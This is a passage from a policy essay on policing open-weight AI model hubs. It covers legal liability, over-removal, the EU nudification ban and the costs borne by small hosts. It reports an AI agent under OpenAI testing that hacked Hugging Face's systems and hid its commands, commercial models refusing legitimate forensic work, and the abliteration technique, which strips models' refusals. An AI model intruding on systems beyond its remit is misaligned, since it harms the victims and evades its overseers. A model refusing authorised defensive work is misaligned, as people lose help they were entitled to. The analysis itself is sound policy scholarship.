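Security researchers have a better-documented complaint, although it concerns closed models. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems. The intruder turned out to be models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability (OpenAI, 2026). Hugging Face's staff needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to learn what the agent had touched.

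They first sent the material to leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code, because the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not identify the models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

Staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own machines. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify which credentials the agent had reached and separate real damage from decoys, in hours instead of the usual days. A later technical account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions. According to that account, open-weight models, GLM 5.2 in particular, deciphered most of the agent's encrypted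 commands. Running the model in-house also kept stolen credentials and attack data inside the company.

People drew larger lessons from this than the facts support. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that David Sacks argued there was no reason to restrict American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle without trouble. Delangue told her that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". His company was more careful in its written disclosure, stating that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

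The refusals Hugging Face met came from closed models, not from a hub or open-weight provider. The case therefore shows how similar filters at open-weight hosts might hinder security work, but it is not evidence that hub policing has already done so. The effect would depend on the kind of policing. If a law made every inference provider filter GLM 5.2 as strictly as the closed models, a company without its own hardware could be refused in the same way. A ban on Chinese weights could have kept GLM 5.2 out of reach even for a company with the hardware. A takedown rule for deepfake models, or a nudity check on image-editing Spaces, would not have affected the investigation.

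Refusals like these also happen outside emergencies, in routine professional work. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) reports that commercial vendors regularly refuse authorised security testing, in which a client pays someone to attack its own systems. The law firm says this can happen even when the tester has a contract and written permission, and that running open weights locally is currently the only reliable way to do such work. It gives no figures for how often vendors refuse.

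Attackers can use open-weight models too, which complicates the case for keeping them open. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, accepts that these models fill a gap for security defenders and opposes an outright American ban on foreign ones. He also points to research showing that people can quickly remove their safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute had just estimated that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, anyone will soon be able to download and alter a model as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

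### Access for researchers and defenders

One answer to the chilling argument is to keep risky material online but check who gets it. Oakden-Rayner proposed this for GPT-4chan, borrowing from medicine, where applicants for sensitive data describe their research and sign an agreement. Applicants for MIMIC, a collection of hospital records, must also pass a course in research ethics.

Some gates on Hugging Face are stricter than others. Users can access the RAD collection of harmful prompts by sharing their contact details and agreeing to its conditions. For its Yotsuba model, frzr-labs promises access case by case, and only to "verifiably legitimate researchers, institutions and safety engineering teams". That is close to what GPT-4chan's critics wanted, but the same page links to a public website where visitors can try the model, so the gate restricts access to the weights but not to the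 output.

Because the uploader decides who gets access, an independent researcher has to persuade a stranger who has no duty to reply. If the uploader loses interest and stops answering requests, no one else can get access. A required course would be fairer to people without an employer to vouch for them, since anyone could take it, but it would test only knowledge, so someone with bad intentions could still pass.

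Vetting by a regulator would take the decision away from uploaders. The EU's Digital Services Act already has a scheme for researchers who want data from large platforms. According to *The Accountability Paradox* (2025), applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Civil-society groups that do scientific research may also qualify. If a legislator copied those conditions for access to dangerous models, a university laboratory would easily qualify. Russo would not qualify without an institution, nor would Hugging Face's own security team, because it works for a business.

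AI companies run vetting schemes that suit commercial defenders better. Uren mentions Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, which give top-tier security firms and researchers access to advanced models for finding software flaws. Mishcon de Reya favours this kind of tiered access, provided that users are accountable for what they do with it. Hugging Face could have avoided its refusals through such a scheme if the scheme covered incident response and the company had already joined. Small firms are the least likely to have applied before an intrusion, and they have no time to apply once they discover one. The vendor also decides who counts as top-tier and can change that decision.

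Legislators could instead write an exemption for research and defence into any law that penalises hosts. Gorwa and Veale describe a similar approach in GitHub's private rules, which include policies for exploits and dual-use hacking tools, so security work need not fall under a general ban on harmful software. But if the legal exemption protects only the researcher, a host still risks a fine whenever it wrongly believes someone's research claim, and its safest choice is still to refuse everyone. The law would also have to protect a host that made a reasonable check and was deceived. The simplest check is to ask for an institutional email address, which would again cause the most trouble for people without one.

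Hugging Face could continue its investigation because it was still free to run a model privately. Policing hubs has little effect on researchers who already have the weights. Hugging Face now advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack happens, and a company that does so can keep using the model if a hub later removes it. Abusers can also keep using their private copies, so the freedom that reduces policing's harm to research also makes policing less effective.

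Private copies are less useful to science, because other researchers need the same model or dataset to check a result. They don't help someone who hears of a model only after its removal, and nobody may lawfully keep a private copy of a dataset that contains CSAM. Hardware is another obstacle. In the comments on Hugging Face's disclosure, one person asked whether smaller organisations could mount this kind of defence without a server full of expensive chips. Another replied that GLM 5.2 would run on four "sparks", small desktop machines for AI work. A company may be able to afford four of them, but that is a lot to ask of a student or a volunteer. Most students and volunteers would have to rent computing power or pay an inference provider, and if that provider had to filter requests, it could refuse theirs, as happened to Hugging Face.

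## Removal of lawful models

People other than researchers could also lose material they have a right to use. Objectors expect serious policing to remove satire, political speech and legal pornography along with abusive material, and they often call this censorship. The word covers at least three situations with different causes and remedies.

States sometimes order a model's removal or block the entire host. China blocked Hugging Face in 2023, and ChinaTalk's *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China's ML Development + Jordan at APEC* connected the block to Beijing's strict control over information. This is censorship in the ordinary sense, and no Hugging Face rule could have prevented it.

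In other cases a host removes a model because it fears a fine or a lawsuit, although no official has mentioned that model. The law still causes the removal, but the uploader has no government decision to challenge in court. Official threats fall somewhere between an order and a general fear of liability. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech the officials dislike.

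A host may also just decide it doesn't want a model, as a magazine may reject an article. The uploader can try another site, though few have anything like Hugging Face's audience.

### Why a host might remove too much

The over-removal argument is that hubs will delete lawful models out of fear of liability, because the harm from those deletions falls mostly on other people. A hub that leaves an unlawful model online may face a fine, legal fees and bad press. If it deletes a lawful model, the uploader loses their work and other users lose a tool, but the hub loses perhaps one non-paying customer.

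Suppose keeping an unlawful model costs a hub $10,000 on average, and deleting a lawful one costs it $100. If a model has a probability *p* of being unlawful, the expected cost is $10,000 × *p* for keeping it and $100 × (1 − *p*) for deleting it. Deletion is cheaper whenever *p* is above 100/10,100, or about 1%. A hub that considered only its own costs would therefore delete a model it thought was 98% likely to be lawful.

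These figures are invented, but they suggest ways to change the hub's behaviour. A legislator could reduce the penalty for honest mistakes or make wrongful deletion more expensive, and cheaper checking would help too. If an employee could establish whether a model is lawful at a cost of $20, checking the model that is 98% likely to be lawful would cost less than deleting it (an expected $98) or keeping it unchecked (an expected $200).

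American hubs do not face these incentives for most user content, because Section 230 shields them from liability. By the same reasoning, they should remove too little, and they apparently do for sexual deepfakes. Hugging Face left up some of the tools that journalists reported, and Transformer found in June 2026 that it had apparently let most of the uploaders keep their accounts. The over-removal argument is therefore best read as a prediction about strict new liability, which evidence from current hubs can test only indirectly.

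### Xi Jinping's singing voice

The best-known political removal on Hugging Face involved models that made China's president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. Their makers used so-vits-svc, free software that converts one singer's voice into another's. The removed models included XiJinPing_Singing and WinnieThePoohSVC_sovits4, the second named after the cartoon bear that Xi's critics compare him to.

In *Ethical issue(s)*, Hugging Face moderator julien-c said that the terms of so-vits-svc prohibited using it for political or religious activities and that impersonating someone without consent broke Hugging Face's own rules. For these reasons, the moderator disabled the first model "until further review" and invited anyone who disagreed to reply. In *Legal issue(s)*, arcadiaaa123 then reported a related Space under the same clause of the software's terms. Staff disabled the Space for the same reasons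 and left the report public "for transparency".

404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* identified a co-founder of the company as one of the people who removed the models. It also found that Hugging Face still hosted models that did essentially the same thing with the voice of Joe Biden, then the US president. Users posted the story under both reports. One asked why the company would "bow to them", and another accused it of pushing Chinese propaganda.

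Neither of the moderator's reasons explains the difference. The rule against impersonation applies to Biden as much as Xi. The clause in the software's terms covers all politics, so enforcing it consistently would mean deleting every political parody made with so-vits-svc. One user also argued that the clause was invalid because it contradicted the AGPL, the free-software licence under which the developers had released so-vits-svc. Enforcing the clause let the developers of a voice converter decide what political speech a hub would carry. Gorwa and Veale describe moderation through licences as creative but potentially unsustainable.

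The suspicion of Chinese influence is based mainly on timing. Only weeks before the story, Hugging Face had confirmed that China was blocking it and called the block "regrettable", so it had a commercial reason to avoid offending Beijing. But no order or request from the Chinese government is publicly known. Another model of Xi's voice, made with different software, was still available in November 2024, about two months after users had filed three reports against it, according to Hugging Face's *Xi_Jinping__RVC_-_700_Epochs_* page. A company trying to please Beijing would probably have removed that model too. Haphazard enforcement of vague rules seems a likelier explanation, and on the public evidence Hugging Face made the decision itself.

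The review apparently never led to reinstatement, since XiJinPing_Singing was still disabled in March 2025. Its Hugging Face description had included a request not to use it for songs insulting Xi, because the model's author lived in China and might get into trouble.

### A dataset for removing Chinese censorship

Chinese developers train their models to avoid or slant certain political subjects. ShrimpMoss is a dataset for undoing that training. It has one set of prompts likely to trigger censorship or propaganda, and another on similar subjects that should not trigger either. The prompts are in English, Mandarin and Cantonese.

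ShrimpMoss is a dataset for removing Chinese government censorship from language models. It contains one set of prompts likely to trigger censorship and another set unlikely to. A user runs both sets through a model and compares its internal activity. If a pattern appears mainly with the censored prompts, the user can edit the weights to suppress it. The same technique can remove a model's refusal to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings or its refusal to explain how to make nerve gas, so a rule against the technique would ban ShrimpMoss along with tools for removing safety training.

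On 5 February 2025, somebody reported the dataset to Hugging Face. Its creator, Nafnlaus (2025), complained on the company's forum in a post titled *Please tell me that HF doesn't actually humour reports from PRC nationalists*. Nobody answered the post. It is not known who filed the report or how Hugging Face responded to it.

The dataset probably survived. In April 2025 another user's Hugging Face profile still listed it among their liked datasets, though this is weak evidence because the list could have been out of date. At most, then, this was an attempted removal. It still shows how a politically motivated complainant could use a reporting system, and a host facing heavy penalties might find it easier to delete an "abliteration" dataset than to work out what it was for.

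### Lawful adult material

Sexual images of consenting adults, or of adults who don't exist, are legal in much of the world. A rule aimed at abuse can also block lawful uses. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned all models of real people, including any used only for ordinary portraits or for images that the person shown had agreed to.

The immediate reason for the ban was commercial, so this case is not direct evidence of the effect of legal liability. Some lawful creators lost their main outlet, while many of the abusive tools remained available. Users organised to save the banned models, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face in July 2025.

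A rule against all models that can generate sexual content would remove far more lawful material, including models for drawing invented characters or artistic nudes. There are few well-documented examples of hubs deleting such models out of fear of the law. The risk is more obvious in automated enforcement, because software that detects nudity cannot determine whether the people depicted consented.

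### What happens when a hub scans everything

Even an accurate scanner makes a lot of mistakes when the thing it is looking for is rare. Suppose a hub holds 2.9 million models, of which 0.5% are prohibited. Its scanner catches 90% of the prohibited models and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The same scanner performs very differently on a category of 10,000 models in which 20% are prohibited:

| | Whole hub | One high-risk category |
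|---|---|---|
| Models scanned | 2,900,000 | 10,000 |
| Prohibited models | 14,500 | 2,000 |
| Correct flags | 13,050 | 1,800 |
| Wrong flags | 57,710 | 160 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | about 82% | about 8% |

Across the whole hub, about 82% of the scanner's flags would be mistakes. A hub that deleted every flagged model would delete 57,710 lawful models and 13,050 prohibited ones, and would miss another 1,450 prohibited models. Most lawful models would stay up, because each lawful uploader has a 2% chance of a wrong flag in either case.

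Improving the scanner enough to solve this would be difficult. If only 10% of flags across the whole hub were to be wrong, and the scanner still had to catch 90% of prohibited models, it could flag only about 0.05% of lawful models, down from 2%. Choosing where to scan would be much easier. A hub could start with image editors whose descriptions advertise undressing, or run a test like AI Forensics' prototype on its most popular image-editing Spaces.

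Narrow scanning also makes human review practical. At ten minutes per flag, one person would need more than five working years to check the 70,760 flags from the whole hub, but about eight weeks to check the 1,960 from the high-risk category. A reviewer could read the uploader's description and test the model before deciding, and the hub could temporarily suspend downloads in urgent cases. Reviewers make mistakes too, but they can recognise a medical model or a political parody that a nudity detector or a keyword search would misclassify.

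### Whether American law treats weights as speech

The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so Hugging Face raised no constitutional problem when it chose to disable the Xi models. An American law requiring it to do so would raise constitutional questions, including whether publishing weights counts as speech.

People who think the First Amendment protects publishing model weights often cite the *Bernstein* case from the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that required a government licence before he could publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that source code can be expressive and that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then changed its rules, so *Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests.

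Weights also differ from source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to express ideas to one another, whereas weights function mainly as instructions for a machine. A programmer can learn how an encryption method works by reading Bernstein's code, but researchers need software to study a model's billions of weights.

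A separate argument is based on what models produce. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's objectives and design its guardrails. Barthold bases the second claim on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision about social media platforms' control over what they display. That decision may also help Hugging Face, since a law forcing a hub to host every lawful model could interfere with the hub's own editorial choices.

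Scholars disagree about how far these arguments go. One essay in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, treats language models as models of speech itself and argues for the strongest constitutional protection. Another, *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, considers SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It calls the First Amendment case against the bill "quite weak", although its authors disagreed about whether the bill was good policy.

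Courts could protect a model's outputs as speech without treating its weights as speech, and even if weights are speech, some restrictions on them could be constitutional. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that computer code could be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Similar reasoning could support a ban on distributing models built to make fake nude images of real people, but a ban on models that criticise the government would be much harder to defend because it would target ideas.

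The two most recent contributions leave the question open. *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin 2026) concludes that a series of rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models. In *Lawfare* in October 2026, Vagle advised building speech protections into any licensing system, whatever the answer. This is sensible, because without those protections the survival of the whole law would depend on how courts classify weights.

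American law has a precedent for such protections. Maryland required cinemas to get a state board's approval before showing a film. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that such a censor must bear the burden of proof, decide within a short fixed period and allow prompt review by a court. Under the same rules, a regulator could not block the release of model weights by leaving an application unanswered for a year.

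Minnesota passed a law against nudification in 2026, and Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it. In Masnick and Gellis's *strict scrutiny* posts on the technology site Techdirt, Mike Masnick condemned both nudification apps and Musk's chatbot Grok, but he called the law "ridiculously overbroad". In September a judge ruled against xAI. According to Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), the court held that xAI's delay of almost three months before suing undermined its claim of irreparable harm, a finding that doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. A company normally has to show irreparable harm to suspend a law before trial.

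### The EU nudification ban

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, tries to separate abusive sexual material from lawful nudity. Since 2 December, it has banned AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing that person in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent makes the material lawful only if it is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". A parallel ban covers CSAM, with an exception where national law recognises a defence, for example for police work or safety testing.

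The ban applies differently to providers, who supply AI systems, and deployers, who use them:

| Who is involved | What the ban prohibits |
|---|---|
| A provider whose system is intended to make such material | Supplying the system in the EU |
| A provider whose system can foreseeably and repeatedly make it without significant technical modification | Supplying the system without reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this and correct misuse |
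| A deployer | Using any system for the purpose of making such material |

The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people acting in a purely personal capacity, so someone who makes a fake nude at home would normally be held accountable under other laws, including criminal law.

The ban exempts a lot of sexual material, including images of people who cannot be identified, cartoonish bodies, and partial nudity that hides intimate parts. It also allows brightening an existing nude photograph, because that does not expose more of the person. The European Union expressly allows providers to develop the technical ability to make such images, as long as they meet the conditions for supplying the system. These exceptions partly address the complaint about over-removal, at least as written.

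The provisions do not mention model hubs. A company that puts its own image editor online is clearly a provider, but when a user creates a Space on Hugging Face, the provider seems more likely to be that user than Hugging Face. If a user uploads only weights, the ban may not apply until somebody turns them into a usable tool, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which needs other components such as a user interface. Hugging Face might still have to act under the separate rules for hosts once it learns of a specific unlawful upload.

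Developers of open models feared being held responsible for what others did with their models. Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that a person who deliberately removes the safeguards from an open model becomes responsible for the result as a new system. The regulation also requires corrective measures to be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and it mentions open-source releases. A developer who cannot recall the weights should therefore not be penalised for failing to do so.

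*Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), by the research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, had asked for some of these limits in April. It called for a precise definition of consent, no general ban on depicting people who don't exist, and liability only for systems without adequate safeguards. The final text largely follows those requests.

### What "reasonable and adequate" requires

The binding part of the regulation does not define "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law but create no duties, list possible measures such as filtering training data, refusing prompts and checking outputs. Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, but a provider doesn't know how much reduction is sufficient.

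A volunteer might add a filter that stops 95% of attempts to undress someone, while a large company's filter stops 99%. The regulation does not specify whether the volunteer has done enough. Perfection cannot be the standard, since Köver reports that users can get around even OpenAI's and Google's blocks. Breaking the AI Act's prohibitions can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, with lower ceilings for small companies. A cautious provider might therefore block all nudity, including images that the law deliberately does not prohibit.

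Stable Diffusion is a harder case because its nudity filter is separate from the weights, so someone running the model at home can switch it off with a small change to the code. If that change counts as a "significant technical modification", supplying the model with its filter may be enough to comply. Otherwise the developer might have to change the weights so that the model can't generate nudity, which is more difficult and could make it worse at drawing bodies for lawful purposes.

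Still, vague standards are common in law, and a fixed percentage would soon be out of date. AlgorithmWatch itself asked for "adequate" safeguards. Image editors with no filter would fail any plausible definition, so the uncertainty doesn't help them. Regulators could clarify borderline cases by publishing a test with sample prompts and examples of acceptable results. National authorities will do most of the enforcing. The German authority, the Bundesnetzagentur, has received just over 40 new posts for its work, so detailed guidance may take time.

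### Victims' rights and the right to appeal

Counting only deleted models leaves out the people those models can be used to harm. A woman whose classmate uses a model to make a fake nude from her photograph never agreed to any hub's terms and cannot protect herself by switching hubs. The EU describes such material as sexual violence and considers banning it a justified limit on free expression because the ban protects other people's rights, including their dignity and privacy.

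A hub can also correct a wrongful removal more easily than a failure to remove a harmful model. It can restore a disabled model within hours, but it cannot retrieve a fake nude that has already spread around a school. That is a good reason to suspend a tool first and review it quickly when a complaint says it is aimed at an identifiable person. The singing Xi models were not as urgent, and Hugging Face could have left them online while it reviewed them.

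A quick suspension is fair only if the uploader can get a mistake reversed. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosts to give reasons when they remove material. All but the smallest platforms must also offer a free complaints process and may not let software alone decide the complaints. The public thread about XiJinPing_Singing invited objections, but it was not a real appeal because it set no deadline and nobody from the company answered the complaint about Biden there. A better process would have a second employee review the decision within, say, a week and restore the model if the decision was wrong. If the hub also published the number of reversals, careless removals would hurt its reputation more.

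Clear limits on what a hub may remove under the law would prevent many of these disputes. A rule against tools intended to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent would not cover ShrimpMoss or the singing Xi models. In its earlier investigation, Transformer found a model on Hugging Face that the rule would cover, because it was explicitly designed to make sexual content using a teenage-looking likeness of an actress.

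## The burden on small developers and small hosts

Second reviewers, appeals and model tests cost money, which small organisations have less of. Objectors argue that duties written with large companies in mind will drive out volunteers and small businesses, who make much of what hubs host. In 2023, nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub belonged to individuals, nine to academic organisations or startups, and two to large technology companies. These figures come from EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a position paper that GitHub, Hugging Face and three other organisations also signed.

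A duty on hosts affects three kinds of small player in different ways:

| Who | How the duty reaches them | What they might do |
|---|---|---|
| People who publish derivative models | The hub turns it into upload rules, forms and declarations | Publish less, or share only with friends |
| Small hubs and inference providers | They pay for staff, software, lawyers and insurance | Raise prices, drop risky models or close |
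| Small firms that build on hosted models | Their host charges more or withdraws a model | Pay, switch models or buy hardware |

### People who publish derivative models

For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who had built image models and released them online. Seventeen had other full-time jobs, among them a hair designer and a physiotherapist. The other two made models on commission. The researchers recruited participants through hubs, social media and the chat service Discord, and asked them to pass the invitation on.

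Each video interview lasted 75 to 90 minutes. Participants described how they made a model, from the first idea to its release. They then read a guideline based on Civitai's safety rules and explained how they would follow it. The last ten participants also chose between several ways of regulating an imaginary platform.

Most of the developers did not object to rules against the worst models. Twelve wanted platforms to act decisively against models that could cause serious harm, such as those for making sexual images of children. The other seven had doubts about strict rules, mainly because they could not be sure their own models were safe. They had built on other people's models without seeing how those were trained, and they could not control how others used the result. One had found people using his model to make pornography, which he had not agreed to. If a hub required uploaders to certify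 that a model could not produce such images, many would have no way to check.

Participants also found the rules vague. The guideline used phrases such as "Take care not to include", but participants wanted to know which images they could train on. One man, who makes memes about football players, worried that a ban on models of real people would treat his jokes as abuse.

Seventeen of the 19 creators relied heavily on other creators for advice and testing, mostly in Discord groups, and some put their group's rules ahead of the hub's. Those rules mainly protected the group's members. A group might expel someone for copying another member's model, but groups did not strictly enforce rules against explicit models unless a member was harmed. A hub that left policing to these groups would probably get good enforcement against plagiarism but very little protection for women whose photographs strangers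 want to turn into nude images.

Six participants shared some things only through private channels. Public release brought a heavy burden of disclaimers, which fits the objectors' prediction that paperwork makes people publish less. But participants also worried about copycats, and one disliked having his work on Civitai because of the pornography there. Stricter moderation might make someone like him more willing to publish.

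Nineteen interviews can't show how many creators share these views, or whether a particular rule made anyone stop. Kang and colleagues recorded what people said about compliance, but didn't measure the hours it took or watch them do it. They noticed people giving socially acceptable answers in pilot interviews and changed their questions to reduce this. They recruited only people who had released a model, so the sample excluded anyone whom the rules had deterred from releasing one. Creators of language models, or people living under European law, might answer differently.

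### A fixed cost for hosts of different sizes

Suppose a law makes every host employ a compliance officer and pay for an annual audit, at a total cost of $150,000 a year. Suppose also that each host previously kept 10% of its revenue as profit:

| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 30% | $50,000 | Loss of $100,000 |
| $5 million | 3% | $500,000 | $350,000 |
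| $500 million | 0.03% | $50 million | $49.85 million |

To recover the money, the smallest host would have to raise its prices by 30% without losing any customers, while the largest would need a rise of 0.03%. Inference providers often sell access to the same open-weight models, so customers can easily move to a cheaper provider. The smallest host would probably close or sell itself to a rival. The largest might gain from the law because it would have fewer competitors.

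A host can also leave a country, as Civitai left the United Kingdom because of the Online Safety Act, according to Kang and colleagues. Civitai had more monthly visits than Hugging Face in 2023, but visits don't necessarily bring in enough money to pay lawyers. Its departure doesn't prove that it couldn't afford to comply, because a company may leave a country when the users there are worth less to it than the cost of compliance.

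Other costs grow with the size of the host. If the host with $500,000 in annual revenue receives 20 complaints a month, and an employee who costs $50 an hour spends half an hour on each, handling them costs $6,000 a year, or 1.2% of revenue. The small-host objection is therefore much stronger against compulsory audits than against notice and takedown.

### Tiers and exemptions

Legislators could reduce the burden by setting lighter duties for small hosts. If hosts with revenue under $1 million only had to handle complaints and file a short annual return, at a cost of $10,000, the host with $500,000 in revenue would spend 2% of it on compliance instead of 30%.

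A sharp threshold could also discourage hosts from growing. A host that grew past $1 million would owe another $140,000 a year. With a 10% margin, it would need $1.4 million in extra revenue to recover its earlier profit, so it might stay small or split in two. Phasing in the duties over several years would make the increase more gradual.

An exemption can also attract abuse. Suppose a filter at a large image host turns away 20,000 people who wanted to undress someone in a photograph, and 5% of them find an exempt host with 4,000 ordinary users. These 1,000 newcomers would make up a fifth of that host's users. One owner may not want them and may have no staff to deal with them, while another might advertise to attract them. Revenue and staff size are poor guides to harm, because an undressing tool can do a lot of damage without earning much or employing anyone.

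Tiers based on risk avoid part of this problem. A host that runs image editors for anonymous visitors would have to add filters whatever its revenue, while a host of speech recognisers would not. A small image host would still face a fixed cost, but regulators or large hubs could lower it by publishing filters and tests. A law could also combine the two approaches by requiring every host to remove an abusive tool once it knew about it, and only larger hosts to undergo audits and file long reports.

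### The draft US order on Chinese models

The draft American order of 2025, described in Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, would have put a much heavier duty on hosts of Chinese models by requiring them to guarantee security and making them liable for any breach.

Many American businesses depend on such hosting. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that companies from startups to the Fortune 500 were adopting Chinese open-weight models because the models are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems. According to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were Chinese in October 2026.

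To insure a host against this liability, an insurer would have to estimate how likely a breach was and how much it would cost. It would have few past claims to use, and neither it nor the host could reliably inspect the weights for hidden behaviour. If it estimated a 1% chance each year of a breach costing $20 million, the expected loss would be $200,000 a year, and the premium would have to be higher to cover the insurer's own costs. The premium would therefore exceed 40% of revenue for the host with $500,000 in revenue, and 0.04% for the one with $500 million.

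Claims might also arrive together. If 100 hosts faced separate risks of this size, the insurer could expect about one $20 million claim a year. But if all 100 ran the same model and it had a hidden flaw, the insurer might pay nothing for decades and then owe $2 billion at once. Insurers tend to cap their payouts for risks like this, or refuse to cover them.

The largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, could manage without insurance because they could pay a $20 million claim themselves. A mid-sized provider might find limited cover. A startup probably could not afford any. If it hosted the models anyway, a large claim would bankrupt it and leave the victims with little. Even a good policy would have satisfied only half of the order, because insurance pays out after a breach but doesn't secure the model beforehand. Hosts could have insured more easily against liability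 under a narrower rule. Such a rule could have made them liable for their own carelessness, such as leaking a customer's password, and protected any host that had run a recognised security test.

Small firms could have lost access to models even if the order never mentioned those firms. Airbnb, the short-term rental company, told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that it uses Chinese models only through approved American providers. Those providers would have had to accept the liability or drop the models. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that DoorDash, a food delivery company, estimated it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. If that work took two engineers, a startup with four would lose a quarter of its engineering time for the year. However, Airbnb and DoorDash are large, and there is less evidence about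 how much time and money small firms would need to switch models.

Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warned that scaring the biggest cloud companies away from Chinese models would "drive startups to sketchier providers", according to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*. Ball's prediction isn't backed by data, but he was pointing out a drawback of a policy that might benefit his employer, which competes with those models.

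The order never took effect. Axios reports that officials who feared stifling innovation stopped it, along with several other plans to restrict Chinese models. Supporters of restrictions regained influence in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. But AsiaOne reported that by 20 November officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company. They were considering a milder rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use.

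The House committees published their report the same day. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the report's 12 recommendations, including a standard for tracing where models come from and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. None of those listed would make hosts liable. As of early December, there is no public sign that the White House has revived the 2025 order.

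A disclosure rule would cost far less than a guarantee, but more than editing a web page. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that a developer can rename a Chinese model and build it into another product without revealing its origin. A small firm that buys such a product may not know that it contains a Chinese model to disclose.

### What the EU AI Act exempts

European legislators faced the same question about small developers while negotiating the AI Act in 2023. The European Parliament's draft placed a list of duties on providers of foundation models, which are large models that can be adapted to many tasks. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* warned that the Act might regulate open-source projects as if they were commercial products.

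EleutherAI and its co-signatories explained which duties a volunteer project could not meet:

- A quality management system normally requires a finished product to set standards for, and staff who know both the law and the technology.
- Independent auditors might be expensive specialists, even though outsiders can already examine an open model.
- Volunteers usually train on somebody else's computers and can't log the energy used. Cloud companies treated some of the figures as proprietary, EleutherAI complained separately.
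- Somebody would have to keep the documentation for ten years, but EleutherAI itself had spent nearly three years as a group of volunteers with no legal entity.

The signatories accepted that every foundation model put into service or placed on the market should meet basic requirements for transparency, data governance, documentation and risk assessment. They proposed heavier duties only for models that were commercially deployed or passed some threshold. Many of the same organisations had signed an April letter, published by Open Future (2023), that supported requirements for all commercially deployed and high-risk systems.

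They got much of what they wanted:

| What they asked for | What the Act provides |
|---|---|
| A clear definition of "AI components" | No formal definition, but a recital describes what the term covers |
| No duties for building components together and sharing them in public repositories | An exemption for most open-source AI systems |
| An AI Office that works with open-source developers | An AI Office within the European Commission |
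| A research exception that allows limited real-world testing | A research exception that excludes real-world testing |
| Duties on foundation models in proportion to their use and reach | Lighter duties for open general-purpose models, unless they pose systemic risk |

The main exemption is Article 2(12), as reproduced by the law firm Osborne Clarke. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or transparency duties. An open-source program that ranks job applicants would normally count as high-risk, and an open-source tool for undressing people in images would fall under the new ban even if its developer is small.

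Developers of open general-purpose models can skip most of the technical paperwork, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. People who adapt such models usually avoid even those duties, because Commission guidelines from July 2025 generally give them a developer's duties only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model.

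The exemptions don't cover every open-weight model. A model whose licence forbids commercial use doesn't qualify, even if anyone can download the weights, because that licence is not free and open-source. Models under some new Chinese licences probably wouldn't qualify either, because those licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement.

Open-source developers also remain subject to the Act's labelling rule. Since 2 December 2026, providers whose generative systems were on the EU market before August have had to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can read (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Someone who runs a free demo purely as a hobby may be exempt in practice, because the Act defines supplying a system on the market as a commercial activity.

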